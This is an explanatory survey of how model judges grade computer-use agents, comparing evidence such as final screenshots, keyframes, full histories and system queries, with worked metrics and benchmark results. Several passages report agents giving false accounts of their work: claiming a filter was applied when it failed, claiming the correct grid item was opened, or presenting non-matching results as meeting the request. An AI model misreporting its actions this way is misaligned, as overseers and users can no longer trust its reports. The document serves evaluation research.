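# What a model judge of computer-use agents is shown: final screenshots, keyframes, full histories or system state

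## What a judge can be shown and how its verdicts are checked

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by looking at screenshots and issuing mouse clicks and keystrokes. It might fill in a web form, edit a spreadsheet or change a setting on a phone. When the agent stops, someone has to decide whether it completed the task, and developers increasingly leave that decision to a second model, the judge. The judge receives the task and some evidence about the attempt, then returns a verdict of success or failure.

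Some judges receive only the final screenshot, while others receive hundreds of screenshots or can open the files the agent left behind. Seven cases follow, after an explanation of the terms and arithmetic they share.

### From the agent's loop to the judge

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want Claude models to control a desktop, describes the basic loop. The developer's program sends the model a task. The model replies with a request, such as a screenshot or a left click at given pixel coordinates. The program carries out the request on an isolated machine and returns the result, and the model makes its next request. The loop ends when the model replies without a request or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

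The end of a run is weak evidence of success. Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results". OpenAI advises developers in its guide to check the saved result before reporting success.

The record of a run is its trajectory. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents it as $(s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, \ldots, a_T, s_T)$, where screenshots $s$ alternate with actions $a$ over $T$ steps. Each screenshot is a frame, and the actions alone make up the action log. Many recordings also keep the agent's written reasoning. An entry in the action log may be only "click 128, 453", which doesn't show what was under the pointer. The trajectory includes system state, meaning the files, databases and settings that the attempt left behind, only where it appeared on screen.

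The older way to score a run is with a checking script, which a programmer writes for each task to inspect a web address, a database record or the contents of a file. The results are repeatable, but Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentHorizon* that scripts become hard to specify when a task has several valid outcomes. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *SeekJudge* that each application needs its own parser, that an update can break the parser, and that stored answers go out of date. For example, the answer to a question about a company's chief executive changes when the company appoints a new one. Human reviewers can handle these problems, but they are slow. Lù and colleagues report that reviewers took 212.5 hours to check 850 items, an average of 15 minutes each.

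A model judge needs no code for each task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses for such judges in work on phone agents. They score agents for benchmarks and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Wrong verdicts distort benchmark scores and, in training, teach the agent the wrong thing.

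### Seven kinds of evidence

The simplest design shows the judge only the final screenshot. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) train agents with a model that judges the last screenshot against the instruction. They use its verdict as a noisy reward and correct for the noise statistically. Other designs include the last few screenshots. Keyframe designs use a rule or a model to select relevant screenshots from anywhere in the run. Some judges receive every screenshot and the action log. Lù and colleagues send up to 300 screenshots and their actions in one request.

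Other designs change the form of the evidence. Wan and colleagues have a model write a few lines about what changed at each step and name the button or field that each click hit, so the judge starts from a text timeline. An accessibility tree is also text, but it comes from the interface itself. It is a structured description of the menus, buttons and fields, provided mainly so that screen readers can read it aloud. Wang and colleagues tested one judge that works mostly from these trees and the list of actions, and another that gets the last screenshot with its tree.

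The fullest design lets the judge query system state. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the judge can run shell commands and Python code and click around in the environment after the agent has finished. The judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026) starts from a tree, a screenshot or both, and can then act in the live environment where the run took place.

The order is rough, and real judges mix these inputs. They also differ in whether they choose their own evidence. Lù and colleagues use the term direct judge for a model that receives a fixed set of evidence in one request, and agentic judge for one that uses tools to choose what it inspects.

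In an invented example, two agents try to "export the March report as a PDF and mail it to Ana", and each fails after thirty steps.

In the wrong-month run, the agent opens the month menu at step 12 and picks February. The menu closes, no later screen shows the month, and the run ends on a mail window that reads "sent". In the unsaved-file run, the agent picks March correctly, but the export fails without an error message. The agent then attaches an old report.pdf that was already in the folder, and the last screen again reads "sent". A successful run would have produced the same screens throughout.

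| Evidence the judge receives | Wrong month at step 12 | PDF never saved |
|---|---|---|
| Final frame | Misses it | Misses it |
| Last few frames | Misses it, unless the window reaches back to step 12 | Misses it |
| Keyframes | Can catch it if the selection keeps frame 12 | Misses it |
| Every frame and the action log | Can catch it if the judge notices frame 12 | Misses it |
| Text made from frames | Can catch it if the text names the month | Misses it |
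| Accessibility trees | Can catch it if the trees cover step 12 | Misses it |
| Queried system state | Can catch it by opening the PDF | Can catch it by checking the file's date |

Even the last row depends on the judge asking a good question. A query that only confirmed that report.pdf exists would pass both runs.

Cui and colleagues compared several of these judge designs on the same runs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model for every judge. The runs came from an agent that solved a little over half the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks with a checking script for each. A judge with the final screenshot matched human labels 73.8% of the time. A judge that also had the full list of actions reached 79.8%, one with the last 15 screenshots and the actions reached 84.7%, and one with access to the live machine reached 92.9%.

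These judges also differed in prompts and procedure, so the rise in accuracy does not isolate the effect of the evidence. On runs by a much weaker agent, adding the agent's action history to the screenshots lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3%. That difference is about five tasks out of 361 and may be noise, though Cui and colleagues suspect that false statements in the agent's text misled the judge.

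### Measuring a judge

To put a number on a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts that they take as correct. These come from human annotators or from a checking script. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed, and the judge's verdicts fall out like this:

| Reference label | Verdict "success" | Verdict "failure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 36 | 4 | 40 |
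| Failure | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge calls successful, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it calls failed, 10%. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it calls successful, 15 of 60, or 25%. Precision is the share of attempts called successful that really were, 36 of 51, or 71%. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 79% here. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 81%.

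A useless judge can have high plain accuracy. If an agent fails nine times in ten, a judge that always answers "failure" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so any judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. For the judge in the table, it is (90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in another way. Two raters who assigned "success" at random, at the table's rates of 51% and 40%, would still agree 0.51 × 0.40 + 0.49 × 0.60 = 49.8% of the time. Kappa divides the observed agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it: (0.81 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.62. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

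Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the same judge, with its 90% recall and 25% false positive rate, grades 200 attempts by a weak agent that succeeds only 20 times, it passes 18 of the 20 successes and 45 of the 180 failures. Its precision drops to 29%, and anyone who uses its verdicts as rewards is mostly rewarding failed attempts.

### Missing evidence and overlooked evidence

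A judge that receives every frame may still pass both of the invented runs. In the unsaved-file run, the input lacks the decisive fact, so the judge needs different input. In the wrong-month run, frame 12 shows the decisive fact, and a judge that passes the run has overlooked it. A better backbone model or a better prompt may fix that error.

Missing evidence also sets a ceiling that one can calculate. Take matched pairs of attempts at a task, one successful and one failed, and suppose that for a share $q$ of the pairs the judge receives identical input for both. Say it answers "success" on such input with probability $p$. It is then right about the successful attempt with probability $p$ and about the failed one with probability $1 - p$, which averages to one half whatever $p$ is. On the remaining pairs it can, at best, always be right. So

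$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - q) \cdot 1 = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

With $q = 0.3$ the ceiling is 85%, whichever backbone the judge uses. Even this bound is optimistic, since it assumes the judge reads everything else perfectly. The same limit holds without literal pairs if $q$ measures how much the distribution of inputs from successful attempts overlaps with that from failed attempts. Cui and colleagues trace such overlap to changes in the file system, application settings and background processes, among other sources. They note that even human evaluators struggle to judge some of these tasks from the screens.

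There is no comparable formula for evidence that a judge is shown but overlooks, but Wan and colleagues isolated the effect. They used 123 attempts that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always gave the judge that screenshot while adding others from the same run. As they added more, F1 fell from 68 to 61. Precision fell from 56 to 45 while recall rose slightly, so the judge was accepting more failed attempts. Noise images that took up the same amount of input caused no such drop, which suggests that the cause was competing content rather than length. The judge used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

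Judges can also rely on the wrong part of their input. *OSReward* (2026) tested many judges on trajectories from four platforms and found that their main error was accepting incomplete tasks as successes, because they relied more on the agent's text history than on the screen. Giving a judge more input can therefore reduce the evidence it lacks while increasing the evidence it overlooks.

### When the reference label is wrong

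All of these measures treat the reference label as correct. In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues tested that assumption in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, using 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and the rest from four benchmarks of web tasks: 24 from WorkArena, which covers office workflows, and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and AssistantBench.

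Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every trajectory using its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 on which the models had disagreed, about the verdict or the kind of failure, and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. Where the two groups agreed, their answer became the label, and a majority vote settled any disagreements. The other 46 trajectories kept the label the models had agreed on.

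The audit confirmed 122 genuine failures. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the benchmark's checker rejected the result. In another 7 (4.7%), the task was broken, and 5 (3.3%) remained unclear. Counting both the wrongly rejected successes and the broken tasks, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

The individual cases are fairly ordinary. One WebArena agent correctly listed the five requested book recommendations and still failed the check. One AssistantBench agent ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Rates ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena to 5 of 23 on both WebArena and AssistantBench, but the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks.

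The auditors' verdicts also depended on what they were shown. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. The number of wrongly rejected successes found fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude Sonnet.

The 10.7% is the share of failure verdicts that were wrong, comparable to the 4 wrong ones among 49 in the table of counts above. It is not the false negative rate, which divides by the number of successes, and the audit did not sample successes. The audit also cannot measure how often the checkers pass a failed attempt, because every trajectory in it was labeled a failure.

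Cui and colleagues checked by hand every OSWorld-Verified run that the benchmark's scripts had passed in their experiments, and found no false successes. Two annotators agreed that 34 of one agent's failed runs, roughly a fifth, were really successes. In one of them, the agent had switched Chrome to Korean with a shell command, but the script accepted only one way of making the change.

Such corrections raised the judges' measured precision considerably, because much of their apparent leniency came from overly strict scripts. On identical verdicts, the judge with access to the live machine had a precision of 79.2% against the scripts and 94.0% against the corrected labels. The judge with only the final screenshot had 73.9% and 85.7%.

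Human labels are imperfect too. The annotators who labelled phone trajectories for Wang and colleagues agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing disputed cases. The two human groups in the audit reached a kappa of 0.59 on their 104 trajectories, which were chosen to include every case on which the models had disagreed. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 278 attempts, chosen because the screenshots did not clearly show the outcome. An independent expert, given exactly the instruction, frames and actions that a judge would receive, matched the final labels 80.9% of the time.

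## Judges that see only the final state: Pan et al. and AgentRewardBench

A judge that sees only the final state takes little compute to run, because it processes no more images for a hundred-step run than for a five-step one. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built two such judges for web and phone agents in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, and later studies still use them as baselines.

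Each judge saw only the final state of the run, as a screenshot or a description of one, but it also received the user's instruction, a log of the agent's actions and any closing reply from the agent. Because the log covers the whole run, the judge can use it to notice missing steps. For example, if a user asks for the most-searched items in a shop, the log can show that the agent never sorted the list. The prompt includes this example as a warning about missing steps.

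### A screenshot or a caption of it

In the end-to-end design, a vision-language model reads the last screenshot directly, writes its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure". Pan and colleagues mainly used GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, and tried the open-weight QWen-VL-chat for comparison.

In the modular design, one model describes the screenshot in text and another, which sees no image, gives the verdict. For the captioner, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned QWen-VL-chat on 1,263 screenshots, using descriptions that GPT-4V drafted and people checked. The captioner also received the output of a text-recognition program. They withheld the user's instruction from it because, when given the instruction, it tended to describe things that the task called for but the page did not contain. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, or GPT-4 then judged the outcome from the caption, the instruction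 and the actions.

A caption loses information, and a judge that reads a caption instead of the screenshot cannot tell what a click logged at pixel coordinates hit. Pan and colleagues left this problem to later work.

They used only the last frame because earlier frames had not helped in preliminary experiments. They suspected that the models of the time could not handle long inputs, so the result is weak evidence about what a stronger judge would gain from the full history.

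The web test used WebArena, which has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites and a script to check the outcome of each task. The phone test used 120 tasks from Android-in-the-Wild, a collection of human demonstrations on Android phones. Android-in-the-Wild has no such scripts, so people judged those runs, and only the web column below measures agreement with scripts.

| Judge | WebArena, against scripts | Android, against human judges |
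|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V on the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| QWen-VL-chat on the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Caption, then Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Caption, then GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |

The WebArena figures are less impressive than they look because the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks. A judge that always answered "failure" would have matched the scripts about 85% of the time, more often than any judge in the table.

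The same base rate limits precision. In 100 attempts with 15 successes, the best judge makes about 18 errors. Its precision is highest if it passes all 15 successes and every error is a failed attempt that it also passed, which gives 15 / (15 + 18), or 45%. So even in this best case, more than half of the attempts it passed were failures according to the scripts.

The Android figures are harder to discount because people supplied the labels. But one of the three agents tested on Android failed almost every task, which makes it easier for the judge to agree with those labels.

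Pan and colleagues also examined 30 wrong WebArena verdicts from each judge. The judges usually had a readable account of the final page but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Misread screenshots caused about 5% of the GPT-4V judge's errors, and details lost in the caption caused about 10% of the modular judges' errors. In one case, the caption gave the public transport time as the driving time. Faulty reasoning caused about half of the errors of the GPT-4V and GPT-4 judges and 70% of Mixtral's. Most of the rest came from ambiguous tasks or success criteria.

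The judges did sometimes miss what was on the page. In one run, the agent tried to fork a software project and the site displayed an error message. Every judge overlooked it and passed the run. This is the simplest case of overlooked evidence, because the judges had only one frame to check and the error was visible in it.

Although the judge's verdicts were imperfect, the agent's WebArena success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms when it retried tasks the judge had marked as failed, for up to three rounds. False negatives did more harm here than false positives, because an agent that repeats a task it has already completed nearly always fails.

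Pan and colleagues also used a judge's verdicts to filter training data for an iPhone agent, raising the number of tasks it completed from 8 to 14 out of 52. But that judge compared the screens before and after each action, so the result is not evidence for judging from the last frame.

### A macOS judge with no action log

Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, reduced the input further. Their judge received only the task description and the final screenshot of a Mac desktop, although the recordings also held the actions, the agent's reasoning and a screenshot for every step. This kept the verdict independent of the agent's own account but left the judge with no evidence of what happened earlier.

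The dataset has 1,260 tasks, 30 for each of 42 built-in macOS applications, and people labelled the outcomes. Five models judged runs by three agents: OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer-use agent and the open-source UI-TARS. Accuracy averaged 65% across the fifteen pairings of judge and agent, and ranged from 52% to 73%. The 73% given in the paper's abstract is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging UI-TARS.

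Model size does not explain the spread. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 68%, 66% and 70% on the three agents, against 61%, 69% and 64% for GPT-4o. Sumyk and Kosovan report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the judges' errors were mostly passing failed runs or rejecting successful ones.

For some of the tasks, the final state doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. The result of "Open Calendar app" is visible on the final screen, but "Filter apps by free in App Store and open the first result" ends on an app's page, and an agent that skipped the filter and opened any free app could end on much the same page. An action log might have shown whether the agent used the filter.

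When the judge's verdict was "not done", the agent received the judge's explanation and tried once more from where it had stopped. Success rates rose by an average of 27% relative to the first attempt. This increase includes whatever the agent would have gained from a second try without feedback.

Sumyk and Kosovan left the question of how many screenshots a judge needs to future work. Wang and colleagues have since tested a final-state judge on phones, and *AgentHorizon* includes a final-frame test on long desktop recordings.

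### AgentRewardBench and its twelve judges

These two studies used different agents, tasks and kinds of label, so their numbers can't be combined. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested several judge designs on the same 1,302 web trajectories with expert labels. The 351 tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama doesn't accept images, so it was not run on VisualWebArena.

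Six experts in web-agent research reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning of each run. They labeled whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. If the screenshots left doubt, the experts could consult the accessibility trees and the website itself, so they had more evidence than most of the model judges.

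Lù and colleagues compared twelve judges, which come from three designs:

- **Pan et al.'s judge**, rebuilt on GPT-4o. It received the agent's reasoning and actions, with the final page as a screenshot in one version and as a caption in the other.
- **The NNetNav judge**, from a system for training browser agents. A model described the change between each pair of successive accessibility trees, and Llama 3.3 rated the run from 1 to 5 on the strength of those descriptions. A rating of 4 or more counted as success.
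- **A simplified judge** by Lù and colleagues. It received the address, action and reasoning at every step, plus either the last accessibility tree or the last screenshot, and answered the annotators' questions in a single reply.

The simplified judge ran on five backbones with the tree and on the four that accept images with the screenshot. On the 1,106 trajectories set aside for testing, it scored as follows, in percent:

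| Backbone | Precision, tree | Recall, tree | Precision, screenshot | Recall, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 83.1 | 68.1 | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 67.7 | 79.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3 | 89.8 | 64.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5 | 86.1 | 64.5 | 78.3 |

No judge reached 70% precision overall. Pan et al.'s design got 67.6% with the screenshot and 67.7% with the caption, so the choice between them made almost no difference once GPT-4o did both jobs. Its recall was about 72%, against 80.3% for the simplified judge, which had the same backbone and nearly the same evidence, so the gap apparently came from the change of prompt.

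NNetNav, the only design that tracked page state throughout the run, had the lowest precision, 52.5%. The simplified judge on Llama 3.3 reached 67.7% with only the last tree and the log. The prompts and rating scale also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of history, but NNetNav's summaries clearly did not make up for what they left out.

Rosset and colleagues counted how the 1,302 NNetNav trajectories ended. In 707 of them the agent ran out of steps, and the experts labelled 94% of those as failures. In the other 595 the agent stopped on its own, and 312 were successes. A rule that called every self-terminated run a success would therefore have had 52% precision and 88% recall, which is about as good as NNetNav.

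### How bad is 70% precision?

Lù and colleagues regard the 70% ceiling on precision as a severe limit, since an agent trained on the accepted trajectories learns from a failure almost a third of the time. That is right for these agents, but much of the problem is that they rarely succeeded. The success rates the experts recorded work out to about 295 successes among the 1,106 test trajectories, or 27%. The GPT-4o judge with the tree recognized about 245 of them and passed about 106 of the 811 failures, a false positive rate of 13%. With the same error rates and an agent that succeeded half the time, its precision would be 86%.

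The error rates probably would not stay the same, though. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) re-analyzed the released verdicts and compared agents that had failed the same tasks. Every evaluator passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than the other agents' failures, by 5 points on average. They passed Llama 3.3's failures less often, by 6.7 points. Claude was the strongest agent in the set and Llama the weakest. Four agents are too few for a statistically significant trend, but Li found the same association among 35 coding agents. The failures of better agents look more like successes, so 86% is an optimistic projection.

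The highest reported precision on AgentRewardBench has also risen since. According to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a judge that selects keyframes reached 73.7% with the same version of GPT-4o and 82.0% with the reasoning model o4-mini, at relatively low recall.

The benchmarks' own scripts had 83.8% precision against the expert labels, higher than any of the twelve judges, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepts "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence containing the same answer.

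On WebArena alone, the scripts marked 53.8% of the successes as successful. Pan and colleagues used WebArena's scripts as their reference on web tasks. If the scripts rejected valid answers at a similar rate in that study, some of the success verdicts counted against their judges were correct.

### What the tree and the screenshot add

Lù and colleagues ran the simplified judge on GPT-4o mini with the screenshot, the tree, both or neither, to find out which form of the final page helps most. All four versions received the goal and the step-by-step log. The last two columns below are not in the paper but are calculated from its precision and recall figures and the count of 295 successes.

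| Final page given as | Precision | Recall | F1 | Failures passed, of 811 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% | 141 | 78.3% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% | 127 | 81.3% |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% | 159 | 83.2% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6% | 147 | 81.8% |

Lù and colleagues report that judges did worse with both the screenshot and the accessibility tree than with the screenshot alone, and conclude that the extra information "distracts rather than assists the judge". That holds for precision, their main measure, where the gap is 2.4 points. But recall was 3.4 points higher with both inputs, and F1 was practically equal. On balanced accuracy, both inputs together did slightly better than the screenshot alone, and the tree alone did best.

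Adding the tree to the screenshot led the judge to accept 20 more failed trajectories and 10 more successful ones. The judge seems more likely to have become readier to answer "success" than to have lost track of the evidence. The gap in precision may also be partly noise, because each figure is computed from fewer than 400 accepted trajectories and has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

With no view of the final page, the judge still recognized 74% of the successes, and its precision was less than four points below that of the best version. It worked from the addresses, the actions and the agent's own reasoning. So when GPT-4o mini served as a "final-state judge", it relied mostly on the agent's log.

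The table does not show whether the drop in precision comes from the length of the tree or the weakness of a small model. Separating the two would require testing the combined input on a stronger backbone and running a control that replaces the tree with irrelevant text of the same length, much as Wan and colleagues used noise images. Lù and colleagues report neither test.

Going from the screenshot to the tree lowered precision by three points with GPT-4o mini as the backbone and by less than one point with each of two others, but raised it by 1.7 points with GPT-4o. Recall rose with all four. So trees don't hurt judges in general, and the three-point loss of precision may be peculiar to the smallest model.

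The results for repetition are a better clue. Every version of the judge received the action log, which shows whether an agent repeated itself, so the final page should hardly matter. Yet GPT-4o mini caught 59.1% of the repetitive runs with neither the tree nor the screenshot, 46.4% with the tree, 18.5% with the screenshot and 16.8% with both. The added input did draw it away from the log, and a single image lowered detection far more than the long tree did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught about 95% of such runs with either input. This suggests a limit of the small model, at least on this question, and gives little support to the idea that long text was to blame.

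### Mistakes that the final page hides

Lù and colleagues sorted the errors of the GPT-4o judges into four kinds, without counting how often each occurred.

The clearest case of missing evidence comes from a shopping task. The user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the item in the second row, second column, and the judge accepted the claim. The run ended on an ordinary product page, which doesn't show where the product stood in the earlier list. A judge that sees only the last screenshot and the log can't check the agent's claim. The frame that shows the grid would reveal the mistake.

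In the other three kinds, the judge could have done better with the information it had. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge credited it with a purchase. A third had to report a driving time that was on its screen but declared the task infeasible. The judge noted that the time was visible and still passed the run.

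The agent's text contributed to at least two of the four errors. This is a problem for final-state judges, because they have only the log to make up for the missing frames. The log records the agent's actions reliably, but the agent's reasoning may be false exactly where the agent went wrong, since an agent that misreads the screen will also misreport it. The macOS judge avoided being misled this way by ignoring the log, but it would have had no better chance with the item in the grid.

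### Disputed labels

The reliability of all these figures depends on the expert labels. A second annotator labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of the success labels. Li counts only 84 test trajectories with two labels and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. That is good agreement, but those trajectories make up less than a tenth of the test set, and two members of the same team could both interpret a task too leniently.

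Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, independently checked the labels. They randomly sampled 30 trajectories that the experts had labelled successful and in which the agent had stopped on its own. One expert reviewed the actions, reasoning and screenshots, and considered 8 of the 30 to be failures.

In one of the disputed runs, the task was to find the item whose image is a desktop screenshot. The agent chose a listing for a spring mattress whose image is a phone screenshot, so the label is clearly wrong. Other disagreements may depend on how strictly one reads the task, since the reviewer followed the Microsoft team's own guidelines and no one checked the reviewer's judgments.

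Eight of 30 is 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it is the share of the annotators' success labels that were wrong (one minus precision). They did not check any trajectories labelled as failures.

If the rate held throughout the benchmark, and the GPT-4o judge with the tree accepted the wrongly labelled runs as readily as the genuine successes, its precision would drop from 69.8% to about 51%. A stricter judge that correctly rejected those runs would have lower measured recall, because AgentRewardBench would count each rejection as a miss.

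## All screenshots or selected ones on live websites: WebVoyager and WebJudge

A judge that has only the last page must rely on the agent's log for everything before it. To address this, two judges for live websites were shown more of the run. WebVoyager's judge, from 2024, could receive every screenshot, while WebJudge, from 2025, received only the screenshots that a model had picked out as relevant.

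### Every screenshot and the agent's answer

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a browsing agent built on GPT-4V and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Coursera. Live pages change, and only 22.3% of the tasks have answers stable enough to list in full, so checking the runs with scripts was impractical. People judged them instead, using every screenshot and action, and He and colleagues tested GPT-4V as a cheaper substitute.

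The judge received the task, the agent's final written answer and the last *k* screenshots, up to the whole run. It did not receive the action log, so it could infer a click only by comparing the screens before and after.

Under the prompt's rules, the judge should trust a screenshot over an answer that contradicts it, but believe any part of the answer that no screenshot shows. The second rule is risky because a false claim about a page missing from the screenshots passes by default.

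For 300 tasks, three people labelled each run, and He and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the consolidated labels:

| Screenshots shown | Runs the judge passed | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The agent had to stop after 15 steps, so even the full set of screenshots was small. The three annotators also reached a kappa of 0.70 among themselves before discussion, and He and colleagues conclude that the judge is on a par with people. That comparison is loose because the annotators' figure measures agreement among individual opinions, while the judge's measures agreement with consolidated labels, which are less noisy. The annotators' figure is also Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters.

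The table's figures also imply that the extra screenshots reduced only the judge's false negatives. With one screenshot, the judge passed 143 of 300 runs and disagreed with people on 74. With all the screenshots, it passed 175 and disagreed on 44. The number of runs passed equals true successes plus false positives minus false negatives. True successes are the same in both rows, so false positives minus false negatives rose by 32, while their sum fell by 30. False positives therefore rose by 1 and false negatives fell by 31.

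Almost all of the gain came from the judge accepting successful runs it had wrongly rejected. This makes sense for tasks with several parts, such as a Coursera task that asks who teaches a certain finance course and what else that person teaches. The two facts may be on different pages, and a judge shown only the second may reject a correct run because it can't confirm the first fact.

The extra screenshots did not reduce the number of failed runs that the judge passed, although some of the screenshots presumably showed the agent's mistakes. In a separate analysis of the agent's failures, He and colleagues attributed 21.8% to hallucination, often a plausible answer that met only part of the request. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest product might name a cheap one it saw on screen without sorting the list. To catch this, a judge has to notice that a step is missing from every screenshot,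 which is harder than finding a fact in one of them.

Agreement also varied with the judge's backbone model. With the full run, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.72 and Claude 3 Opus 0.60. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each gave the highest success rate to the agent that ran on the same model. Claude 3 Opus passed 61.6% of its own agent's runs, while GPT-4V and GPT-4o both ranked that agent last. The agent's written answer could be one source of this bias, since the judge reads the agent's own prose.

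### Cutting a long run to its last screenshots

Fifteen screenshots fit easily into one request, but a hundred or more cost more to process and may exceed the model's input limit. The simplest solution is to keep only the last *N* frames. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory for web agents, ran WebVoyager's judge on only the last five. Its agents also stopped after 15 steps, so five frames covered at least a third of a run, compared with a twentieth of a hundred-step run.

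An agent usually sets filters, enters dates, chooses a sort order or finishes the first half of a two-part task in the discarded frames. In the invented wrong-month run, which has thirty steps, the judge sees the decisive frame 12 only if *N* is at least 19.

Losing a screenshot is more serious for WebVoyager's judge than it would be for one with an action log, because the agent's answer is then the only remaining account of that step. The prompt also tells the judge to believe the answer when the screenshots don't show the relevant information. The 300-task comparison shows no sign that this raised false positives, but it covers only one agent on short runs.

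### How WebJudge selects its screenshots

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. *An Illusion of Progress?*, by researchers at Ohio State University and Berkeley, challenged those numbers. A simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. The researchers built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Human reviewers judged that four of the six agents tested succeeded on about 30% of the tasks, and that the best, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61%.

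Their judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. **Extract key points.** A model reads only the task and lists the requirements it states, such as a location and a minimum rating for a restaurant. The prompt forbids unstated requirements, but it turns words like "cheapest" or "latest" into a requirement to use the site's sorting function.
2. **Score each screenshot.** The model receives one screenshot at a time, with the task and the key points. It describes the image, explains whether it shows a necessary step or necessary evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot that scores at least 3.
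3. **Give the verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the action log, the kept screenshots and the reasons it gave for keeping them. It answers "success" or "failure".

The third prompt is strict about process. If the task asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails. It also fails if the agent types all the requirements into a search box instead of using the filters, because the search results may not meet them.

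Judging a run with *n* screenshots takes *n* + 2 model requests, so long runs are expensive to judge. To cut the cost, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to do the scoring. This version, called WebJudge-7B, needs only two requests to a large model, however long the run is.

*An Illusion of Progress?* sets the threshold at 3 and reports no results for other values, so it is unknown how much the verdicts depend on that choice. The paper does not state a maximum number of kept screenshots, and later descriptions of WebJudge give limits between five and fifty. The best-supported figure for the released version is fifty, given by Zhang and colleagues, who copied the prompts from WebJudge's public repository. That cap would affect only runs with more than fifty screenshots above the threshold.

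### Why WebJudge ignores the agent's answer

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer for two reasons. Some agents, such as the early web agent SeeAct, don't return one, and a judge that needs it can't compare all agents on equal terms. The answers are also unreliable. In one run, the task was to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. The agent Browser Use presented a list as if it met the request, but the cars were in Wisconsin and California. In another, it reported the most recent job openings without sorting the list by date.

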